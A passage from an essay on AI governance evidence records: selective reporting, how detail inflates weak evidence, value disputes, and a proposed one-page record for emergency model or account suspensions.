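Some safety engineers fear that paperwork will replace safety work. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that after the first Nimrod safety case failed, consultants' fees for a second one exceeded £3 million. The same article quotes Lord Cullen's view that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the six qualities Haddon-Cave wanted in safety cases, which include being succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning written by the people who run the system. A release board can also ask what the developer changed because of the record. If a developer compiles 300 entries and changes nothing, either the product was already in excellent shape or nobody was looking for problems. The offshore operator, by contrast, could point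 to the missing shutdown valves it found while writing its safety case.

Authors can also select the evidence that suits them. An outside review only partly corrects this, because outsiders depend on what others have published. Much of Epoch AI's data came from the AI companies' own system cards, and a test that a company never mentioned could not affect the index. Developers could make selective reporting harder by publishing totals, such as how many flaws a model reported and how many turned out to be real.

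Detail can also make weak evidence seem more authoritative than it is. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues added irrelevant facts about the brain to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with these facts included, and the effect was strongest for bad explanations. An evidence record full of hashes, intervals and status labels could affect a minister in the same way, particularly since experiments on structured analysis have not shown that structure reliably improves judgement.

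A record makes errors easier to find, but only for readers with the time and skill to look, and many decision-makers have neither. To measure how much the format itself affects confidence, researchers could give one group of officials weak evidence in a plain memo and another group the same evidence in a full record, then ask both how confident they are. If the group with the record is more confident, the format is misleading them. Until someone runs this test, compilers should put the weakest claim that the decision depends on on the first page.

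The hardest objection to answer is that the real dispute may be about values or power. The Minnesota farmers would not have accepted the power line just because a panel found it harmless. Agreement about what Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5 would not have settled who should control such models. Schneier's deepest complaint about Mythos Preview was that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and even a perfectly accurate record would not give Anthropic the right to decide that.

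Power also affects who gets to review. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new advisory committee members, which career staff used to do. Politically chosen reviewers could follow every rule for keeping a good record and still produce the answer their patrons want. A record can at least show which disagreements are about facts, so that each side has to defend its values openly instead of presenting them as technical findings. Legitimate authority still has to come from a law, a contract or an election rather than from the record.

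### A one-page record for emergencies

The FDA official's complaint that committees are slow has some merit. Even after a positive vote, the median time to approval for a new drug was 74 days. That would be too long to wait when an attack could be imminent.

In an emergency, weak evidence can justify a short pause. If a pause costs C per day, an attack would cause a loss of L, and the pause would prevent it, then stopping for a day makes sense when the chance p of an attack that day satisfies:

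p × L > C

If the pause costs $2 million a day and an attack would cost $200 million, a daily chance of attack above 1% justifies the pause. An official could reasonably believe the chance is that high after one credible phone call. But the estimate was made for one day, and officials have less excuse for not testing it with every hour that passes.

The Atlantic Council article on the Fable 5 shutdown proposes rules for government orders that suspend a widely used model. Officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before issuing the order and send the finding to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The time limits are sensible, but "ongoing" harm is too strict a test for the first few days, because officials couldn't act on a dangerous flaw until someone had exploited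 it. A better rule would allow a pause of a few days for a credible threat and apply the stricter test to any extension.

The first record could fit on one page. Suppose that Northgate learns on 20 May that someone is selling a Heron customer's login:

| Field | Northgate's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and time | Suspend this customer's account at 2:30 p.m. on 20 May. Leave the other accounts running. |
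| Reason | A thief could use the login to get attack code. |
| Evidence | A screenshot of the offer, saved at 2 p.m. Nobody has confirmed that the login is genuine. |
| Evidence against | The account's logs show no unusual requests this week. |
| Milder option | Reset the password. Rejected because the thief may control the customer's email. |
| Stronger option | Suspend every account. Rejected because nothing suggests a wider theft. |
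| What we don't know | How the seller got the login, and whether there are others |
| Next check | The security team reports by 6 p.m. |
| Expiry | 2:30 p.m. on 22 May, unless the safety director renews the suspension with new evidence |
| Signature and copies | The safety director signs. The customer and an outside reviewer get copies by 3 p.m. |

The director could complete this page within half an hour, since "we don't know" is an acceptable entry. Filling it in also commits Northgate to a deadline for learning more. A government would need two more fields, for the legal power it is using and the company's reply. On 12 June, more than four hours passed between the call that Anthropic's source described and the arrival of Lutnick's letter, enough time to write such a page and send it with the order.
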